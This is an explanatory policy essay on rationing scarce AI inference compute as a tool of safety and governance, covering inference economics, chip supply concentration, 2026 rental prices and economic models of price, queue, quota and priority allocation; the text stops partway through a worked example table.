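# Rationing Scarce Inference Compute as a Tool of AI Safety and Governance

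## What inference compute is, and the argument that rationing it gives control

Inference compute is the chip time used to run a trained AI model, as opposed to training it. A developer trains a model once, over weeks or months. Inference happens afterwards, every time someone asks a chatbot a question or runs a program that uses the model. Both need expensive specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In 2026, the companies selling inference often could not meet demand, so they had to choose whom to serve. Rationing means sharing out a scarce supply by rule instead of by price alone. The allocator is the company or public body that makes the rule.

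Inference compute matters for AI safety because a model can't do anything without chips to run on. If chips are scarce and a few firms hold most of them, whoever allocates them may in practice decide which AI agents run.

### What happens when a model runs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Providers, which sell inference as rented chips or as access to a model, meter its use by the token. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI describes two stages of inference. In the first, prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and save intermediate results in fast memory to avoid recomputing them. In the second, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips have to load the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the saved results for all the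 text so far. Calculation speed usually limits prefill, while decoding has to wait for data to move in and out of memory.

Epoch AI's worked example is Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. Loading all of them to produce one token for one person would be very wasteful, so providers process many people's requests in a batch, with a single load of the weights serving everyone in it. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips reaches its best output at about 870 simultaneous users when each request carries 8,000 input tokens, and at about 130 users when each carries 25,000. After fitting the calculation to real measurements, Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce roughly forty times fewer output tokens per second on requests of 128,000 tokens than on requests of 8,000.

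### Why an agent uses so many more tokens than a chat

Agents produce these long requests. In an agentic deployment, an identifiable operator sets a model to work through many steps with tools and little human input. A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, opens files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Each step is a new call to the model that includes the whole history so far.

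If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the agent has gathered 60,000 tokens after 30 rounds. But the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens of input, because the earlier material is input again in every later round. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Providers discount re-read text because saved results spare them most of the work of processing it. But in the paper's breakdown of the bill for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-read text was still the largest item at every stage of the job, even though an output token cost about 80 times as much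 as a re-read one.

Token use also varied by up to thirtyfold between runs at the same task, and the runs that used the most tokens were no more likely to succeed than those with middling use. When asked to estimate their token use beforehand, the models guessed too low, and their estimates tracked actual use only loosely (the best correlation was 0.39). Anyone allocating tokens by task would have to accept this unpredictability.

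Other counts are far lower. Anthropic reported in 2025, in a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The gap is probably due to the kind of work, because Bai and colleagues looked only at long software repairs. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, agents used about five times as many tokens as people did, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*. One person can also run many agents at once. By June 2026, users inside OpenAI at the 99th percentile of use of the coding agent Codex regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day.

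### Who stands between the chip and the agent

Nvidia designed about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and accounted for over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. Most of these companies outsource manufacturing, and TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron mostly make, and on lithography machines for the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 per cent of both the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and the capacity for joining it to processors in 2025.

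Finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI counts these five as the largest hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind shares its parent company's chips with other Google products and outside cloud customers. Developers then divide their compute between research, training and inference. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for inference.

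The agent's operator is at the far end of the chain, and might buy access to a model from its developer or rent chips and run an open model on them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that inference separates roles that training tends to keep together, because the developer who trained a model is often not the deployer who serves it, and the user who sends the requests is separate from both. A chip maker can therefore decline to sell, a cloud company can close an account, and a developer can cut off access to its model.

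### The older case for governing AI through compute

The idea of using this supply chain to govern AI predates the 2026 shortage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), written by nineteen researchers, several of them at OpenAI, contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models. The latter are information, which anyone can copy once it gets out. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties that it says make them feasible to control.

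Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips in big buildings that draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by cutting its power if necessary, and capacity that one user is occupying is unavailable to anyone else. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs. Very few firms make the chips, so a government that wants to intervene has only a few companies to deal with.

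Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use these properties to see what AI developers are doing, to enforce rules, and to steer resources towards some projects and away from others. They call this last use allocation, and it is the closest their work comes to rationing. Most of their examples expand access, such as subsidised chips for academics or for research on clean energy and public health. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add the bolder idea that a government could hold a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to change the overall pace of AI progress. They also warn that control over compute can help the powerful keep their power, and that "some things are better ungoverned".

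Their case for governing compute rested mainly on training. They knew that most AI compute already went to inference (Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90 per cent of its own workload), but they doubted that anyone could govern deployment reliably. Running a single copy of a model takes little compute, so an inspector could easily miss it, and a thief or a hostile state could run a stolen copy undetected. Harm also doesn't always depend on scale, since a model would need to design a dangerous pathogen only once.

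### Ord's point about the shift to inference

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI companies have begun to get better results by spending more compute while a model works on a task, and that this changes what compute governance can control. According to the evidence he cites, using ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as using three to ten times more compute in the main training run, though the gains tend to flatten after a few tenfold increases.

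An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), has a rule of thumb for this, counted in powers of ten:

effective scale = training scale + 0.7 × extra inference scale

A model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and given 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference should perform about like one trained with 10²⁷ operations, since the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The EU's AI Act puts its extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model would fall below the threshold.

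Ord describes several consequences that matter for rationing. Unlike a big training run, inference does not need one giant site, so companies can spread it over many places and more suppliers. That makes it harder for governments to follow AI by watching the largest data centres, checking the identity of cloud customers or controlling chip exports. But a model that needs 100 times more inference can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. Having the model's weights then matters less, whether they were stolen or published by the developer, and access to chips for running it matters more.

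In February 2025 Ord claimed that heavier inference would "derail" governance by training thresholds, but by October he had softened this to "potentially undermine." The analysis also assumes that companies use the extra inference to serve customers. Ord finds the effects much more ambiguous if they use it to train better models instead.

Ansari reviewed the EU threshold, the since-revoked American one and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them puts any obligation on inference. As of April 2026, researchers had no comprehensive framework for governing inference, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

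### How rationing differs from other controls

Rationing needs a shortage. This distinguishes it from other controls it is easily confused with, several of which also work through chips.

A ban applies however much compute there is. The EU's AI Act, for example, outlaws certain kinds of social scoring. A licence lets people go ahead once they meet its conditions, with no fixed total to divide up; one proposal that Sastry and colleagues discuss would require a licence for access to large amounts of AI compute. A training-compute threshold places duties on a model's developer based on how much compute was used to train it. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk and its developer takes on extra obligations, but the threshold doesn't limit how many people the model may serve. An export control restricts sales according to the buyer's country.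 In October 2022, for example, the United States barred sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations.

Rationing divides a scarce supply among users who are all allowed to have some. Some of Apple's software engineers, for instance, can reportedly use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. An allocator could also set an operator's share at zero, which to that operator would look just like a ban. The economics are different, though, because in a shortage other customers are waiting for the same chips. Turning one away therefore costs the seller little, and rivals may have no spare capacity to offer.

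### The argument in five premises

Put together, the shortage, the short list of firms that hold the chips and Ord's shift towards inference suggest an argument with five premises.

1. The shortage lasts. Demand for inference stays ahead of supply for long enough to build a policy on.
2. The deployments that matter for safety need the scarce compute. The agents most likely to cause serious harm have to draw on the same chips that everyone else is short of.
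3. An allocator can tell them apart and refuse them. Someone in the chain can pick out such a deployment among a mass of ordinary requests, and has the technical and legal means to turn it away.
4. Refused deployments cannot run elsewhere. Leakage, the share of refused activity that carries on with compute from another source, stays low.
5. The allocator uses the power for safety. The power does not fall to capture, which here means its use for the benefit of the allocator or of favoured parties.

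Conclusion: rationing gives practical control over which agents run.

The argument works only if all five of its premises are true. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are is only about 33 per cent. Most of the premises are also matters of degree. A shortage can last six months or six years, and leakage can be slight or nearly total, so "practical control" could mean anything from stopping a deployment to making it slower and more expensive.

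Premises 1 to 4 establish only that an allocator controls which agents run. Premise 5 is needed to link that control to safety, because an allocator could satisfy the first four and use the power to hold back a competitor, which would make nobody safer.

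## How scarce inference compute is, and how long a shortage lasts

The argument for rationing depends on a lasting shortage, meaning that buyers want more compute at the going price than sellers have to offer. High prices alone are not a shortage. If providers raise prices until demand falls to match supply, anyone who pays can have compute, and no seller has to choose between customers.

A jump in demand affects hourly chip rentals and longer contracts differently, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent. Providers post a fixed price for hourly rentals and seldom change it, so the chips run out when demand jumps. Buyers and sellers privately negotiate the longer contracts, which make up most of the volume, and those prices can move much sooner.

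By March 2026, hourly rentals had sold out for every type of chip. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 of Nvidia's older chips, and half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Renters held on to the chips they had, and some split up their clusters and sublet them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" because it lacked compute (quoted in Tunguz, 2026). This was a shortage in the strict sense, and it led to usage limits for ordinary customers.

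### What exactly is short

An inference provider needs finished chips, memory, electricity and a building to put them in, and any of these can hold up the rest.

In 2026 the main constraint seems to have been the chips themselves. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, chip packaging and data-centre power had been the limit in earlier years, but hyperscalers now wanted to buy more than TSMC's most advanced production lines and the memory makers could supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a similar account on an earnings call quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He said cloud companies had told him that they started working on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

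Rising memory prices also worsened the shortage, though less obviously. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for ordinary server memory to reach four to five times the previous year's level in early 2026. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which kept chips off the rental market.

Others, such as Creative Strategies in *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, think electricity is becoming the main limit, and point to forecasts that power demand from American data centres will grow 3.4 times by 2030. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2026 will slip to 2028. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, lists logic chips, memory and power as the three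 big bottlenecks and expects ASML's lithography machines to be the next one, according to a summary on SemiWiki (2026).

Inference compute can stay scarce even when there is a glut of chips. If data center buildings and power run late, chips pile up unsold, because they can't run inference until they are installed and powered.

### Epoch AI's estimate of supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's chips could produce. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, from the Blackwell generation then on sale, ran one model, Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025 there were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI modelled them as 48,000 racks of 72 chips. Each request produced 1,000 tokens of output from 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input, and the two longer inputs represented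 agents. Each user had to receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable.

For the shortest requests, the time a GB200 rack needs to serve a batch of B users is:

time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B, in milliseconds

The first term is calculation time, about 1 millisecond per user for prefill and 0.5 for decoding. The second is the time spent moving data. Loading the model's weights 1,000 times, once for each output token, takes 869 milliseconds in total, and moving saved results adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. Only the larger term counts, because the rack can do prefill calculations for one batch while it moves data to decode another.

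The two terms are equal at about 870 users. Above that, output levels off at about 670,000 tokens a second (1,000 × B tokens every 1.5 × B milliseconds). A more detailed calculation gives slightly over 600,000.

Real chips run below their rated speeds. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and got the best fit by assuming that chips reach 65 per cent of their rated calculation speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, with a 5-millisecond delay at each step. These assumptions lower the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. The correction is an extrapolation, since even the largest benchmark runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

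The estimate for all 48,000 racks is 20 billion output tokens a second for 8,000-token requests, 6 billion for 25,000-token requests and 500 million for 128,000-token requests.

### How many agents one rack can serve

A rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second can give 35 tokens a second to about 11,400 agents at once (400,000 ÷ 35). The 870 users in the formula are the smallest batch that gets full output from the rack. More users can share it, each at a slower speed, down to 35 tokens a second.

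A rack's ceiling of 11,000 agents applies to short requests, but agents send long ones. Dividing Epoch AI's world totals by the number of racks gives about 125,000 tokens a second per rack for 25,000-token requests, enough for some 3,600 agents. For 128,000-token requests, it gives about 10,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 agents. All the Blackwell racks in the world could run about 14 million agents sending requests of that length.

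The figure of 300 is probably too low for real agents, because they use no chip time while waiting for a test to finish and Epoch AI's figures leave out the compute saved on re-read text. Even so, the range from 300 to 11,000 makes it hard to convert any ration counted in agents into chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate of demand

Demand is harder to measure. Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output. If it processed eight input tokens for every output token, it generated about 130 million output tokens a second, which the Blackwell racks could easily supply. If requests were short or medium in length, the racks could also have handled all the tokens processed worldwide, which Epoch AI put at around 5 billion a second.

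On these numbers, there were enough chips in late 2025 to handle usage at the time, so the case for a lasting shortage depends on usage growing faster than supply. Epoch AI expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while Google's token count and the worldwide count have both been growing about 10-fold a year.

Epoch AI also estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple's allowance of $300 a day would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, about 14 million engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

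At those growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of about 2.9 each year (10 ÷ 3.4). The table gives rough estimates of how long demand from engineers alone would take to exceed the capacity of the Blackwell racks, which depends heavily on the starting point.

| Input per request | Supply, tokens a second | Demand starts at 200 million | Demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
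| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 3 years | under 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 10 months | already short |

Epoch AI describes its estimates as highly uncertain. It doesn't know how large the models behind today's tokens are, how much of the growth comes from small models, or how much longer requests are getting. Price changes also affected the growth figures. The estimate leaves out the other 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and including it would make the dates later. But it assumes every Blackwell chip is used for inference, while OpenAI used only about half its compute that way in 2025. It also omits efficiency gains, which could move the dates in either direction because they make tokens cheaper to produce and make more uses worth paying for.

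### Rents in 2026

Rising rents are further evidence that demand outran supply for most of 2026. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Rents for the next generation, Blackwell, rose faster. Ornn's rental price index had the Blackwell B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April, as Tunguz reported.

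Prices kept rising until the autumn, then fell part of the way back. The table gives Ornn's late-November prices, taken from the Chinese financial news report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The peak prices are calculated from the percentage falls in the same report.

| Chip | Peak | Late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 9% |
| H200 | about $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
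| B300 | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

Rents had fallen from their peak, but the B200 still cost almost four times as much to rent as in early March.

News about SpaceX, the rocket company that also rents AI chips to Anthropic and Google, unsettled investors. SemiAnalysis told clients in late November that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). That is about what SpaceX's biggest customers pay, so small renters no longer paid extra for scarcity. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX was already offering them to others for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate.

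SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, disputed what this meant. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for the tightly connected clusters that suit training, and that the average rent SpaceX charged was going up. Musk also said Anthropic wanted to rent much more. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says Anthropic executives had told analysts earlier in the month that the SpaceX deal would not continue past the middle of 2027. Both sides have a commercial interest in what they say, since Musk benefits from high rents and Anthropic from appearing willing to leave.

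Evidence from other sellers soon followed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), an account of the same findings, reports that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent out the excess.

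That same day, TechCrunch reported that several price indices were fairly steady. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, thinks the brokers may have noticed misallocated chips rather than a drop in demand. However, the indices mostly cover specialist cloud companies, while hyperscalers dominate the market.

### Why the shortage might last

The strongest reason to expect a long shortage is the growth in token use. If it keeps growing about three times as fast as the capacity to serve it, a few slow months would make little difference to how long the shortage lasts. November fits this pattern in one respect, as paid token use rose 79 per cent that month, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

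SemiAnalysis adds that demand barely responds to price. If a company gets back five to ten times what it spends on AI tools, rents would have to rise a lot before it cut its use. Large AI developers also renew their leases on old clusters, so those chips don't become available to others. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some startups that sell inference on rented chips now buy their own because they have had trouble finding capacity.

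Some of the November slack may also have had a one-off cause. A new American rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and suppliers redirected chips to the United States. Costlier borrowing and slow data-centre construction also cut orders for new chips, which would limit the supply of inference later.

### Why it might not

The chip rental market has already been through one full cycle. H100s rented for around $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. By October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. The two prices are for different kinds of rental, so they exaggerate the drop, but SemiAnalysis also says providers had plenty of chips in 2025 and competed on price. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, attributes that year's falling rents to small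 providers, while the hyperscalers barely changed theirs. Within six months the market went from an expected surplus to a shortage.

Shortages also inflate demand. A company that fears it won't get chips next spring rents more than it needs now and keeps what it has. SemiAnalysis called the 2026 squeeze self-reinforcing for this reason, because providers who saw supply tighten rushed to order more hardware. The process can also reverse. Once renters believe chips will be available, they stop hoarding, and the spare capacity returns to the market all at once. The startups now looking for someone to take over their servers seem to be an early case.

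In June, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. These counts understate the growth in capacity because each newer chip does more work.

Customers' spending has grown more slowly than their token use. The average price of a token fell 39 per cent in November, so spending rose only 8 per cent, after rising 40 per cent in October. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in price to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. The fall in price also counts against part of Epoch AI's forecast, that a crunch would push up the price of tokens from large models. Anthropic's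 token prices roughly halved between late August and late November, even as B200 rents rose by about half.

Developers can't keep paying more for chips while charging less for tokens indefinitely. Either token prices will recover, or developers will rent fewer chips and rents will fall further.

On balance, the evidence supports repeated shortages better than one long one. The early 2026 shortage was severe, and another seems likely if use keeps growing at close to its present rate. But nothing in the record shows a shortage lasting for years without a break, and the first premise requires one long enough to build a policy on.

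### What a glut would do to the lever

A rack of 72 Blackwell chips earns $720 an hour at $10 per chip, the low end of SpaceX's new price. If a provider turns a customer away and the next in the queue moves in a day later, the refusal costs about $17,000. If the rack stands empty for three months, it costs about $1.6 million. Refusing a customer out of caution is therefore cheap in a shortage but a serious expense in a glut, particularly for a provider with few customers. Anthropic alone brought in nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家.

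With 50,000 H200s on offer below the market price and startups subletting their servers, a customer who has been refused compute has more sellers to try. Some of these sellers probably have little experience checking who their customers are.

If Musk is right about which rents are falling, spare capacity appears first in the kind of compute an operator would look for after being refused. In racks like those in Epoch AI's estimate, 5,000 chips could run about 21,000 agents with long contexts, so someone who wants to run a few thousand agents doesn't need the large, tightly connected clusters that are still getting more expensive.

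A developer could still cut off access to its own model when compute is plentiful, because customers can't get that model from just any seller of chips. But that is ordinary refusal of service, which doesn't require a shortage.

A provider can change its terms in a week, but a government needs much longer to set up a ration. The American wartime plan for sharing out metals arrived after the shortage it was meant for. A ration for compute would have to be ready in advance and start only when chips ran short. Posted prices would be a poor trigger because providers rarely change them. SemiAnalysis thinks the best quick measure of demand is the share of hourly rented chips in use, but a government would need providers to report it.

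## Price, queue, quota and priority list as ways to share a shortage

A government that wanted a rationing plan ready before the next shortage would first have to choose a rule for sharing out the chips. The basic options are price, queue, quota and priority list, and they differ most in how much the allocator has to know about the users.

### What the allocator has to know

A seller who allocates chips by price raises the price until demand matches supply. The seller needs to know only whether chips are running out or sitting idle, not what buyers use them for.

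In a queue, the seller sets the price below the level that would match demand to supply and serves requests in order of arrival, so users pay less but have to wait. The seller needs to know only when each request arrived.

A quota gives each user a fixed allotment for a given period. The allocator needs a register of users, a meter, and a basis for setting the amounts, such as equal shares or a percentage of what each user asked for.

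A priority list gives each user a priority rating, which determines whose orders are filled first but not how much anyone gets. The allocator fills every order with the top rating, then works down the ratings until the chips run out, usually partway through one. This method takes the most information of the four, because the allocator has to classify every user and check what users say about themselves.

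Providers already mix these methods. In *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, Zhu (2026) examined prices on one large router of AI requests on 31 October 2026. The median price for priority service was twice the standard price for the same model, and the median price for slower service was half the standard price. Providers keep these ratios the same whether their chips are busy or idle, so when demand jumps they rely on queues and rate limits, a kind of quota.

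Two of Zhu's other points complicate any ration. First, fast answers require small batches, so every token a provider sells at high speed displaces more than one token of slower work, and the total supply depends on who gets it. Second, traffic on one public marketplace was 2.6 times as heavy in the busiest hour of the day as in the quietest, so a low-priority agent that can wait until night may still get everything it asked for.

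### Weitzman on prices against quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a planner should set a price and when a quantity. A planner who knows everything can get the same result either way, because every quantity has a price that produces it. Setting the right price also takes "exactly the same information" as setting the right quantity. The choice matters only when the planner is unsure.

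In Weitzman's model, a planner wants a producer to make the right amount of some good but doesn't know exactly what production costs. Under a fixed quantity, the producer makes that amount whatever the cost turns out to be. Under a fixed price, the producer makes more if costs are low and less if they are high. The expected advantage of the price is roughly:

Δ ≈ σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

- Δ is the expected gain, in benefits minus costs, from naming a price instead of a quantity.
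- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, around the planner's estimate.
- C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises as output grows.
- B″ is how steeply marginal benefit changes. It is negative, because each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

The first term is the harm done when output misses the best level, and the second is the saving from letting the producer respond to its real costs. Price is the better tool when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. With σ² = 4 and C″ = 1, for example, a marginal benefit slope of B″ = −0.5 gives Δ = −1 + 2 = 1, which favours price, while a steeper slope of B″ = −3 gives Δ = −6 + 2 = −4, which favours quantity.

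Benefits are steep when missing the right quantity by a little does great damage. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where an official who only set a price for flights might get too few. A cap on AI agents would make sense for the same reason if harm jumped once more than some number were running. If each extra agent adds about the same amount of harm, a fee would do better.

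In a shortage, nobody can quickly change the number of chips. Weitzman found that Δ, the advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity, falls close to zero when capacity is fixed, because both then lead to nearly the same output. The remaining question is who gets the chips. Weitzman discussed this kind of problem in a footnote about petrol, where the planner doesn't know how much each driver values a gallon. A price does better than fixed rations when there are many users whose needs vary independently, since each can adjust. It does worse if the planner sets it too low and some people end up with nothing. If the planner knows the total supply, Weitzman thought ration tickets that people may resell would work better than either.

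He also noticed that companies almost never use prices to share resources internally. Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale in the 1960s and gave up. Apple's daily token allowance for its engineers is an example of sharing without prices.

### When rationing reaches need better than price

People often defend rationing on the grounds that price gives scarce goods to the rich. Defenders of price answer that an equal ration gives too much to people who hardly want the good and too little to those who badly need it. Both are right, according to Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, which works out when each effect dominates. A buyer's demand is:

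x = A − Bλp + ε

Here p is the price, and A and B are constants. The term λ, which averages 1, measures how much an extra dollar matters to the buyer, so it is higher for poorer people. The term ε, which averages zero, measures how much the buyer needs the good compared with other buyers.

The ideal allocation would give each person an average share plus their own ε. An equal ration ignores ε, so its average squared error is the variance of need, V[ε]. The market price p̂ responds to need but also to income, and its average squared error is B²p̂²V[λ]. The advantage of price over rationing is the difference:

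δ = V[ε] − B²p̂²V[λ]

Price does better than rationing when needs vary widely and worse when incomes are very unequal. Suppose V[ε] is 9, B is 1 and V[λ] is 0.25. At a market price of 4, δ is 9 − 4 = 5, so price does better. If a worse shortage pushes the price to 8, δ is 9 − 16 = −7, so the equal ration does better. Income matters more as the price rises, so the case for rationing gets stronger as a shortage gets worse.

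Weitzman also rewrote the formula in measurable terms. Price is the better method if differences in need account for more than half of the variation in demand at the market price, and income for the rest.

The model assumes that supply is fixed and that need and income are unrelated, and it ignores who receives the money buyers pay. For AI safety, its biggest gap is that ε covers only what the user wants and leaves out effects on other people, so a fraudster with an urgent use for compute counts as needy.

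### Paying for a place in the queue

A provider can also let customers choose their own rank. *Priority Service* (Chao and Wilson, 1987) proposes that the seller of a scarce good offer a menu of contracts, with more reliable service costing more. If supply falls short, the seller cuts off customers on the cheapest contracts first. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (Hanser, 2026) explains that, in electricity, a customer's choice of contract fixes their place in the order of curtailment. The seller learns from these choices how much customers value reliability.

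Chao and Wilson found that, for this to work, each rank's price should equal the expected cost of the same service on a market where prices move freely. Suppose an hour of chip time would sell for $2 on the 60 per cent of days when chips are plentiful and $10 on the other 40 per cent. A top rank that guarantees an hour every day should cost 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = $5.20 a day. A bottom rank that works only on plentiful days should cost 0.6 × 2 = $1.20 a day.

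A customer who values an hour at v does better with the top rank if v − 5.20 is more than 0.6v − 1.20, which means v is above $10. The customers who choose the top rank are exactly those who would have paid the market price on a day of shortage, but nobody has to run a market that day.

A few priority classes are enough to get most of the benefit of ranking customers. McAfee, in *Coarse Matching*, proved that two classes achieve at least half the gain of infinitely many, under standard assumptions about how values and supply vary, and 75 per cent when values are spread evenly. The result can fail if a handful of customers value the service far more than everyone else, because the best two-way split then separates only those few and leaves everyone else in one class. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, adds that customers' preferences need to be stable. That may not hold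 for operators of agents, whose token use can vary thirtyfold between runs at the same task.

Inference providers typically sell two or three fixed-price tiers, according to *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), which presents an auction for places in the queue. Providers save chip time by processing requests with the same opening text together. A queue sorted purely by bid breaks up these groups, which made average delays up to 12 times longer in the paper's tests. The paper's auction uses bids only to order the groups and the requests inside them. It increased the total value to users by 12 to 18.6 per cent over a queue that ignored bids, with almost no extra delay. A government priority list that cut across the groups would probably cause similar delays.

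Buyers seem willing to sort themselves by how patient they are. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) calculate in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* that a seller offering two speeds would earn 26 to 66 per cent more profit than one offering only the best single speed, because impatient buyers choose the fast one.

Paid priority can still leave many people worse off. Chao and Wilson's scheme leaves nobody worse off than random rationing, but only if the seller refunds the extra revenue equally to all customers. *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues* (Corvalan, 2025) compares a single free queue with one that adds a paid fast track and no refund. People who stay in the free queue wait longer than they would in the single queue. Whether someone gains depends only on their income, not on how much they value the service. People on middle incomes pay for the fast track but would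 have preferred the single queue, so strong sales of a priority tier don't prove that customers like having one.

### An example with fraud, coding and hospital agents

None of these models includes harm to outsiders, which is a safety ration's only concern. An invented example shows how much this omission matters. A provider has 100 units of chip time, and three groups of agents want 130 in total.

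| Group | Units wanted | Worth to the user, per unit | Effect on others, per unit | Net social value, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud agents | 20 | $12 | −$15 | −$3 |
| Coding agents | 80 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Hospital agents | 30 | $4 | +$8 | $12 |

The hospital agents do the most good, but mostly for patients, who don't pay for the chips. The best split of 100 units is 30 for the hospitals and 70 for coding. The methods compare as follows.

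| Method | Fraud | Coding | Hospital | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 80 | 0 | $740 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 15.4 | 61.5 | 23.1 | about $846 |
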